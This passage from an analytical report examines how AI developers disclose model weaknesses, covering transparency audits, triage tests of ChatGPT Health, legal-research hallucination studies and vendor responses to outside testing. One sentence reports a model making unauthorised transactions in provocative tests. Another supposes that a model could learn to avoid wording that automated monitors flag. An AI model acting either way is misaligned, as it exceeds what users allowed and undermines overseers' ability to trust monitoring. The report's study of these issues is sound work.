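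This example also shows a danger in precise figures. Either percentage could mislead a bank that used the other method, and a stated error rate for drug interactions could be wrong for a hospital with sicker patients. A developer should therefore say how it measured the rate. The explanation takes more space, but a rate from a known test is still a better starting point than a general warning.

Developers already describe some safety failures precisely. In tests of office work designed to provoke failures, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%. The rate fell to 4.3% with instructions on when to ask the user for approval. A company could use these results to decide which payments need a human signature, though the rate should be lower in ordinary use.

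Anthropic's card has more than 200 pages, of which 49 assess whether the model behaves as intended and about three cover the healthcare and legal results. The company may reasonably consider deception by a powerful model a more serious risk than a bad contract, but lack of space does not explain why a card this long has so little detail about professional work.

### Does disclosure improve with each release?

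The best recent evidence on changes over time is about how developers train models, not where the models are weak. Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 models or model groups from 17 families in *What Carries Forward?*. They scored each on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

The average score was 8.9 out of 24. When the researchers compared each release with the previous one in its family, the score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek scored 6 for each of its first three entries, then 5, 4 and 3. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8.

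These figures are weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to six would occur about a third of the time. The audit also left out closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and older releases had more time to accumulate documentation. Islam and Zaman point out that a lower score does not mean a developer withdrew anything or hid it deliberately. The audit does show that developers don't reliably keep disclosing what they disclosed before. Even an unchanged total can hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but the newer model gained three points and lost three others.

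Two of the 24 questions have some bearing on weak fields. One is how much of the training text came from each domain. Only three of the 41 entries met that requirement, and none of those three was among the 27 whose developers had released the trained model but not most of the material behind it. A law firm therefore can't find out whether such a model learned from much legal text. The other question is how much the training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. Some developers gave partial information, but no entry met that requirement, so readers can't tell whether a good score in law partly reflects questions the model had already seen.

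Islam and Zaman took their questions from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score developers on what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use. The 2025 index found that transparency had declined after improving in 2024, with persistent gaps on training data and computing power. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google received no point on the indicator for disclosing which of its products supply usage data for training. Disclosing this could help outsiders judge whether a model had learned from professional users, but a pharmacist could not tell from even a full score on these indicators which drug interactions the model misses.

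### Are there good reasons to say so little?

Developers can argue that a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. No company could test a model on every profession in every language, or describe every failure it found. Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards around models that did one thing, such as detecting smiles, and *EvalCards* (2025) argues that their guidance does not fit today's general models well.

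But a developer could start by listing weaknesses in the fields it advertises. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google presented the model as excelling at legal and financial work, and reported leading results on Harvey's legal benchmark and on a test of financial research. Google could draw a list of limitations from the tasks the model failed on those tests. For the many fields that nobody has tested, a short statement that they are untested would be enough. The argument that a model has too many uses to cover is therefore reasonable for forestry but weak for law.

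A second defence is that weaknesses change with each update, so a detailed list would soon be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues had already considered this in their second sample card, which covers two versions of a model that detects toxic comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. They concluded that developers should update the card with every release.

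Developers already revise cards when they want to. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and corrected the health scores on September 22, explaining in a dated change log that it had set up the evaluation wrongly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an update to the Gemini 4 Argon card on October 13, two weeks after launch. Google also describes some models' limitations by pointing to an older card, which assumes the weaknesses have stayed much the same, so it can't easily use this defence for those models.

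The concern that nobody reads long cards is more convincing. Gemini 4 Argon has a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, found scores in the safety report that he could not interpret. A sole practitioner is unlikely to notice, as he did, that Google switched between two older models for its comparisons, so that Argon always came out ahead.

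A short summary for each profession, with the details further back, would help more than another hundred pages. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a similar system, which combines information from many sources and presents it differently to researchers and other readers. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Even if there are no duplicates, the results cover less than 3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Many pairs make no sense, such as an image test for a text-only model, but a lawyer or doctor who looks up a particular model will often find no result to summarise.

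## Releasing health tools before their errors are measured

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to its first users on January 7, 2026. Independent researchers began testing its advice two days later and found serious errors, but there is still no agreement on how common such errors are in ordinary use.

ChatGPT Health lets people connect medical records and fitness apps to ChatGPT, so that its answers take account of their test results and history. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI gave a small group access, started a waiting list and planned to include all users on the web and iOS within weeks. The announcement says that physicians' feedback shaped how urgently the product encourages people to see a clinician, but does not say how often the product got the urgency wrong.

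OpenAI had commercial reasons to move quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) describes a race among technology companies to become the "front door" to consumer healthcare. Google had already announced a partnership with b.well, which supplies medical records to ChatGPT Health.

### The first independent test

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage is advising more. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health between January 9 and 11. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They collected 960 answers by presenting each of these 60 cases in 16 ways, varying the patient's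 race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient repeated false reassurance or alarm, such as a friend's remark that the symptoms were nothing serious.

Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90). In half of the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The other half had a single correct answer:

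| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, advising a visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, usually by suggesting a scheduled doctor's visit and never by suggesting the emergency department.

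The emergency figure comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The error rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. In a supplementary test of stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 answers. Adding those answers to the original 64 would lower the overall rate to 17%.

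These percentages suggest that the product recognised textbook emergencies but was less reliable when the danger lay in how an illness might progress. One asthma answer identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The percentages don't estimate how often the product misses real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to it.

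The test was also smaller than the number 960 suggests. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations had little effect on the advice, so the researchers had not really tested the model 960 times. Testing the model on 16 similar descriptions of one asthma attack does little to show how it would handle a different emergency.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether a banner linking to a suicide hotline appeared when patients described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when he added normal laboratory results. Only four of 14 versions of such cases triggered the banner.

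That result matters because the product's main attraction is that it can use a person's medical data. Adding findings such as laboratory results raised its overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. But it under-triaged 56.2% of the emergencies with such findings and 46.9% of those without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Connecting medical records might therefore improve the advice most people receive while making it worse for a few who are in serious danger.

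### Does the answer format explain the errors?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the company welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI continually updates the model.

The test differed from a normal conversation because the product had to choose one of four lettered options, rely only on the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. A reviewer had suggested letting the product answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format, which made answers easier to compare, and listed it as a limitation. They doubted that real users would get better advice, since people often leave out symptoms.

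Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They gave the original 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first with the original prompt and then rewritten as a patient might describe them. The models answered the rewritten cases once in their own words and once with a single letter. Two AI graders converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. The table shows under-triage in the four emergency cases, with ChatGPT Health's results from the original study for comparison.

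| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, all 16 variations | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Asthma, with findings | 81% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

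The measured error rate rose from 17% to 50% when the models could answer freely, whereas it should have fallen if the artificial format had caused the errors. But the free answers were often more sensible than their grades indicated. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The grading scale has no level for "today", so the graders often recorded this as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

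Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers made the need for urgent care depend on something the patient would have to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the model could change its advice. Neither study tested this, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend testing it with scripted replies, so that every model receives the same information when it asks.

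In the researchers' first experiment, which used 17 cases of their own, models did 6.4 percentage points better with natural messages and free answers. On an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 answers when it could write freely, but in none of 25 when it had to choose a letter. The researchers initially argued that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but withdrew that general claim when the larger experiment gave the opposite result.

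OpenAI was therefore right that the test's format matters, but there is no good evidence that ordinary conversation makes the advice safer. The re-run also can't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the product was unavailable in the researchers' region, so they tested only general models. Even the asthma errors are open to dispute, since the physician who audited a sample of the answers doubted that immediate emergency care was the only defensible advice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

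Later tests of general chatbots found lower error rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in four of 50 answers to high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker referred one for a phone call with a nurse. With only five cases, however, a chatbot that missed 45% of emergencies would still have a 5% chance of getting them all right.

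### OpenAI's figures and the wider release

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that its free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, had improved substantially. OpenAI had asked physicians to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated the model's answers higher than those the physicians had written. The panel also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss warning signs or fail to refer someone to care.

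OpenAI also used automated monitors to look for possible factual problems in real health conversations. The share of responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71% in two months, a large improvement. But a relative fall doesn't show how many problems remain. The rate could have dropped from 10% to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. OpenAI counts billions of health messages a week. Even at 0.29%, a billion responses would include 2.9 million with a flagged problem.

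The monitors may also miss the errors that matter most in an emergency. A chatbot could tell someone who needs an ambulance to see a doctor tomorrow without getting any fact wrong. The percentage could also have improved because people asked easier questions, or because the model learned to avoid wording that the monitors flag. OpenAI may have ruled out these explanations, but outsiders can't do so from the percentage alone.

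On July 23, about six and a half months after the first release, OpenAI began offering the product to all adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people ask health questions each week and that physicians had tested the product extensively before this release, but it gave no rate of missed emergencies. According to The Week's *How AI could change your trip to the doctors*, OpenAI did not respond when CBS News asked whether the product was equipped to recognise when a user should seek professional help.

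The wider release also changed how the product worked. Among people with early access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the separate Health space. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. This could make medical information available when someone needs it unexpectedly, but it also means a test of the January product did not cover how people would use the July version.

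### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to ChatGPT Health can repeat the first test, because Ramaswamy and colleagues published all their prompts and the answers. Researchers can also test OpenAI's general models through its API, though those tests may leave out ChatGPT Health's own instructions and safeguards.

But outsiders can no longer use the January version, which ran on GPT-5 mini. By July, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users had GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models may have fixed the asthma errors. If so, OpenAI could easily show it by publishing their results on the same 60 cases, but neither its June report nor its July announcement includes them.

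Outsiders also can't examine a representative sample of real conversations, or check how many of the monitors' flags were correct and how many errors the monitors missed. Most importantly, they don't know what happened to the users. OpenAI had published no data on patients' outcomes after they used ChatGPT Health, according to *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), an October article on a Russian technology site.

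### When members of the public use a model

A model that can give good medical advice is of little use if the person leaves out an important symptom or ignores the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant imagined being in a described medical situation, named possible conditions, and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

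When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Much of the loss occurred during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because users had not given them enough information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answers. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users were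 not good at identifying the correct ones.

Some errors came from the models. When two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these problems. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of exam questions about the relevant conditions correctly, while people using it were right less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. A developer therefore can't use simulated patients to find out how well the public will use its product.

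The three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is. The participants were also not ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

A Chinese study reached a more positive result with LungDiag, a tool built on GPT-4o, one of the models in the British study. *دراسة حديثة*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, describes the randomised comparison, which enrolled 2,400 adults without medical training. LungDiag users answered 70% of questions about respiratory cases correctly, compared with 55.4% for people using conventional web search. The scores were 81.2% and 54.5% on diagnosis, but only 53.4% and 47.1% on urgency.

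LungDiag included specialist knowledge about respiratory disease, and the researchers turned off AI features in the control group's search tools. Either of these could help explain why LungDiag did better than the models in the British study. But neither study found that a chatbot helped people much in judging how urgently they needed care.

### An audit of health misinformation

People also ask chatbots about diets, supplements and treatments, where bad advice may do harm more slowly. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each. Experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to choose an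 ineffective treatment or come to harm.

The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote prompts to push chatbots towards bad advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes their warning that this may have overstated the problem. The chatbots have also changed a great deal since early 2025. The audit therefore can't show that half of today's health answers are bad.

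Its comparisons between topics and question formats are more useful. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A developer that tested its chatbot mainly with multiple-choice questions about well-known diseases could easily miss these weaknesses.

### The case for early release and the case for measuring first

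Hundreds of millions of people were already asking ChatGPT for medical advice before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. If OpenAI had held the new product back, most of them would probably have kept using ordinary ChatGPT, without their medical records. For someone who can't afford a doctor or must wait weeks for an appointment, the alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or no advice at all.

Developers also learn things from early release that are hard to learn in a laboratory. Without real users, OpenAI would have struggled to discover that most health conversations took place outside the space it had built for them. And models improve so quickly that a long trial may produce results about a product nobody uses any more. Bean and colleagues published their paper in 2026, but they tested models from 2024.

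However, a developer can learn only from errors it finds out about, and it can seldom tell from usage logs that someone followed advice to wait and became seriously ill overnight. Fast updates therefore don't guarantee that this kind of error will disappear.

Even a low error rate can affect many people at this scale. Suppose one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users has an emergency, and ChatGPT under-triages 8% of them, the rate in the respiratory test. That would be 24,000 people a week. Both rates are only illustrative here, and many of those people might have waited just as long without a chatbot. But the possible harm is large enough to justify a careful test before release.

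The argument about rapid progress is a good reason not to wait for a five-year trial, but it hardly justifies skipping a test that can be done in days. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their 960 answers in three days, and OpenAI could have run a similar test before January 7. It could also have used the months of limited access to study how real people described their symptoms and whether they followed the advice.

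### Evidence that could decide between them

Individual stories can't show how often health tools help or harm people. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke* recounts a Reddit post about a family that went to hospital because ChatGPT recognised a stroke. A US pastor, however, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed a nearly fatal blood clot in the lungs.

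A more useful study would compare similar people with and without the product and follow them until it is clear what care they needed. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the decisive test is how such tools perform in real-world triage. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that examined the care people intended to seek after using an AI symptom checker and the care they received. The study found that the tool led to more appropriate use of healthcare. A similar study of ChatGPT Health would be much more informative than another set of written cases.

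Google was cautious in its early use of AMIE, its medical chatbot. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that 98 patients talked to AMIE before seeing a doctor, while clinicians watched for danger. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though the researchers found one invented fact and clarified medical points in five cases. This is encouraging, but with only 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

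Larger trials are possible too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients, whose clinicians worked with or without AI help. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The trial found no sign that the AI had caused harm, but it could not rule out a modest benefit. The AI assisted clinicians, who can catch a model's mistakes more easily than patients can.

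A trial of a consumer product would need to be much bigger, because most users don't have emergencies. Suppose that 10% of people with an emergency wait too long when they use web search, and 8% do when they use ChatGPT Health. A trial would need about 3,200 emergencies in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in a thousand has an emergency, each group would need about 3.2 million people. Few outside researchers could recruit so many, but OpenAI has enough users. Some have connected their medical records, which, with their consent, could show whether they reached hospital in time.

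OpenAI would have a strong case for releasing ChatGPT Health early, even if it sometimes gave bad advice, as long as people with it got emergency care at least as reliably as people without it. If they got it less reliably, the company would need to show that it finds and corrects dangerous errors quickly enough to make up for the harm. Its 71% figure isn't evidence of that, because it doesn't measure missed emergencies.

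## How vendors respond when outsiders find errors

When researchers reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of emergencies, OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect real use and said it keeps updating the model. Companies that sell legal research, web search and hospital software have given similar replies. Whether such a reply is fair depends on what the company had claimed, what access the testers had, and whether anyone retested the product.

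### Legal research marketed as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both launched AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters claimed its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. This method can still produce errors if the search returns the wrong document or the model misinterprets the right one.

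*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these tools with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Because the vendors restricted automated access, the researchers pasted in each question by hand. People with legal expertise graded every answer. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source. A second person graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the original grades (a kappa of 0.77).

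| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The specialised tools did better, but fell far short of what their marketing claimed.

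Some of the errors show that a tool can keep a promise about citations and still give a wrong answer. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis' narrow sense. Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible.

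### The dispute over access to Westlaw

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and articles by the company's own lawyers. Thomson Reuters replied that the study had tested the wrong product, as LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports.

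Thomson Reuters had reason to object that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Greg Lambert, who works for a law firm, gave the Westlaw tool a question that Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong, and it answered correctly. But the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times. Once the company gave them access, they found that the tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

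Thomson Reuters then reported that its own tests on hundreds of real legal questions showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

That explanation can't easily account for the gap. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on about 67 of the 202 questions. The least typical questions were probably the 22 that contained a false premise and the 30 that asked for a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion. If the tool had hallucinated on all 52 of these, and if every incomplete answer counted as accurate, it would have been accurate on 90% of the other 150. But Magesh and colleagues found that it handled false premises well. Dahn may have had other questions in mind, or the company's lawyers may have graded more leniently. Outsiders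 can't tell, because the vendors have not published their internal data, a complaint that LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes from a legal blog.

Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the vendors implied in their marketing. They did not claim that a lawyer would see a 33% error rate in daily work.

LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study had found, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than it did, and that an upgrade in late April 2024 had dealt with many of the problems. It also promoted the study in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which advertised Lexis+ AI's lead over Ask Practical Law AI. That lead came from the same grading as the hallucination rate LexisNexis disputed.

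In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (August 2024), Dahn proposed replacing the word "hallucinations" with "errors", because people often use "hallucinations" to mean only invented material. The broader word is more useful to buyers. In April 2026, a US appeals court criticised a lawyer for a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool. LLRX reports that the cases in the brief were real, but that it contained false quotations and misleading arguments. One brief can't show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, and the lawyer had a duty to check it. But a guarantee that every cited case exists would not have prevented these errors.

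### Google's health summaries

Google has called AI Overviews, its search summaries, "helpful" and "reliable". The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported in January that one had wrongly advised pancreatic cancer patients against eating fatty food. Specialists normally recommend the reverse, and they warned that patients who followed the summary could be more likely to die, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Other summaries gave false information about liver tests and wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer.

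The Guardian didn't need Google's permission to test its AI summaries, since anyone can type in a search. But the results were hard to reproduce. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) reports that the Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, got different summaries when it repeated the same search. The Guardian also gathered examples of bad advice, not a random sample of summaries, so its investigation does not show how common bad advice was.

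Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reports that Google objected that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and argued that the summaries link to reputable sources. Google also said that the vast majority of the summaries are factual and that their accuracy is similar to that of featured snippets, the web page passages it places at the top of some results. Readers can learn little from that comparison without an error rate for at least one of the two.

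In the NYU study, physicians rated AI Overviews about as highly as two specialised medical tools, but hospital clinicians wrote the questions. A cancer patient who asks what to eat may word the question differently and be less likely to notice a dangerous answer.

Nine days after the Guardian printed its findings, Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had removed some of its AI health summaries. In *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory also criticised how the company displayed warnings that its medical advice might be wrong.

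### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic records software for hospitals, released a statistical formula that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Hospitals could test Epic's sepsis model without Epic's data because they had their own patients' records. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an early outside test in 2021, and other hospitals published more. These tests generally report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results for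 Epic's first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons these results differed from Epic's own. One is that the model treated antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion.

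Epic released a revised model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. It reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The source that Wong and colleagues give for this figure is a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic in February 2025. They then compared the two models on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems:

| Measure | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
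| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits that involved sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site, and Epic's own figures held up well. But a hospital would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The 60% detection rate also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

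As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the revised model and more than 100 were still using the original, by Epic's count.

### When each response is justified

Vendors are right to dispute a test that used the wrong product, unrealistic questions or only part of an answer, but they should then supply what was missing. Google could publish the full summaries behind the incomplete screenshots, and Thomson Reuters could publish a sample of its test questions, answers and grades, with clients' details removed. Otherwise buyers have to choose between a critic's published error rate and a vendor's figure from private tests.

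Thomson Reuters proposed a consortium to develop legal benchmarks. In May 2026, *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) presented the company's own benchmark, CoCoBench. A vendor's benchmark can be useful, as HealthBench shows, but it can't settle a dispute about whether that vendor judges its own products fairly.

A vendor may also truthfully reply that it has replaced the version tested. The old error rate is then a poor guide to the new version, but the reply doesn't include a new rate. LexisNexis could have repeated the test on its upgraded tool. If the upgrade had halved the hallucination rate from 17% to 8.5%, 202 questions would probably have been enough to show it, because the standard error of the difference would have been only about 3.3 percentage points. LexisNexis later withdrew from a voluntary benchmark. It told Artificial Lawyer, for *Vals Publishes Results of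 First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), that it withdrew because another upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate".

A vendor that upgrades its product often enough can respond to every test by saying that it covered an older version. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly. Vendors also add functions that the older tests never covered. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise that lawyers can compare the laws of all 50 states "with one easy search". Lawyers can't judge that promise from the 2024 results, so the vendor should provide evidence for the new function when it advertises it.

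Fixing the fault is usually the best response, provided the vendor fixes the cause and not just the published example. Magesh and colleagues warn that correcting individual errors may leave the general problem unsolved. They withheld half their data from publication so that future models could not memorise it, but the vendors had already received every question through their own websites. A convincing check would therefore use new questions of the same kind. Epic's revision passed such a check on new patients, although a large study across several health systems did not appear until 2026.

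A vendor that doesn't yet know how to fix an error can narrow the feature. Users lose little when a vendor removes an AI health summary, because the ordinary search results remain. But the removal works only if the vendor also removes the summaries for other wordings of the same question. Limiting a tool's sources doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on its vendor's own material and gave incomplete answers to most questions, yet nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

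Restricting access is much harder to justify. Thomson Reuters was already selling AI-Assisted Research to law firms when it refused the researchers' requests for access. A company may have a better reason to refuse if it needs to protect confidential documents or if the product is an unfinished prototype. Large customers' tests don't replace independent testing, because the results may stay private. Magesh and colleagues mention that Paul Weiss, a law firm with annual revenue of more than $2 billion, evaluated Harvey's legal AI tool but published no results.

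### Contracts that forbid publishing results

Some software contracts forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's permission. These terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after the database researcher David DeWitt. In *DeWitt Clause*, a discussion on a Google developer forum, a user interprets the terms for Spanner, a Google database, as allowing customers to run benchmarks but requiring Google's written consent to disclose the results.

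At least one AI company appears to ban publishing benchmarks. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks terms of service, lists such a ban in the July 2026 terms of Luma AI, which makes video-generation models. The site labels this type of clause as common and counts it on 281 of 352 platforms, but the share that ban publishing benchmarks is probably far lower. The category must include much more than benchmark bans, because the site counts 4,244 other provisions of the same type, or about 15 for each of those 281 platforms.

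Researchers regularly publish tests of general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so any restrictions in those companies' terms have not prevented this. Bans on publishing tests could do more harm in specialised fields such as law, where few people other than paying customers can use the product. Even a contract that allows publication can limit how much testing is practical. LexisNexis' terms prohibit automated access, so testers must enter questions by hand, which is manageable for 202 questions but not for 20,000.

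Vendors have some reason to worry about what customers publish, because a customer may set the product up badly and a competitor may design an unfair test. But a contract could deal with this by requiring anyone who publishes a result to describe the method and give the vendor a chance to reply.

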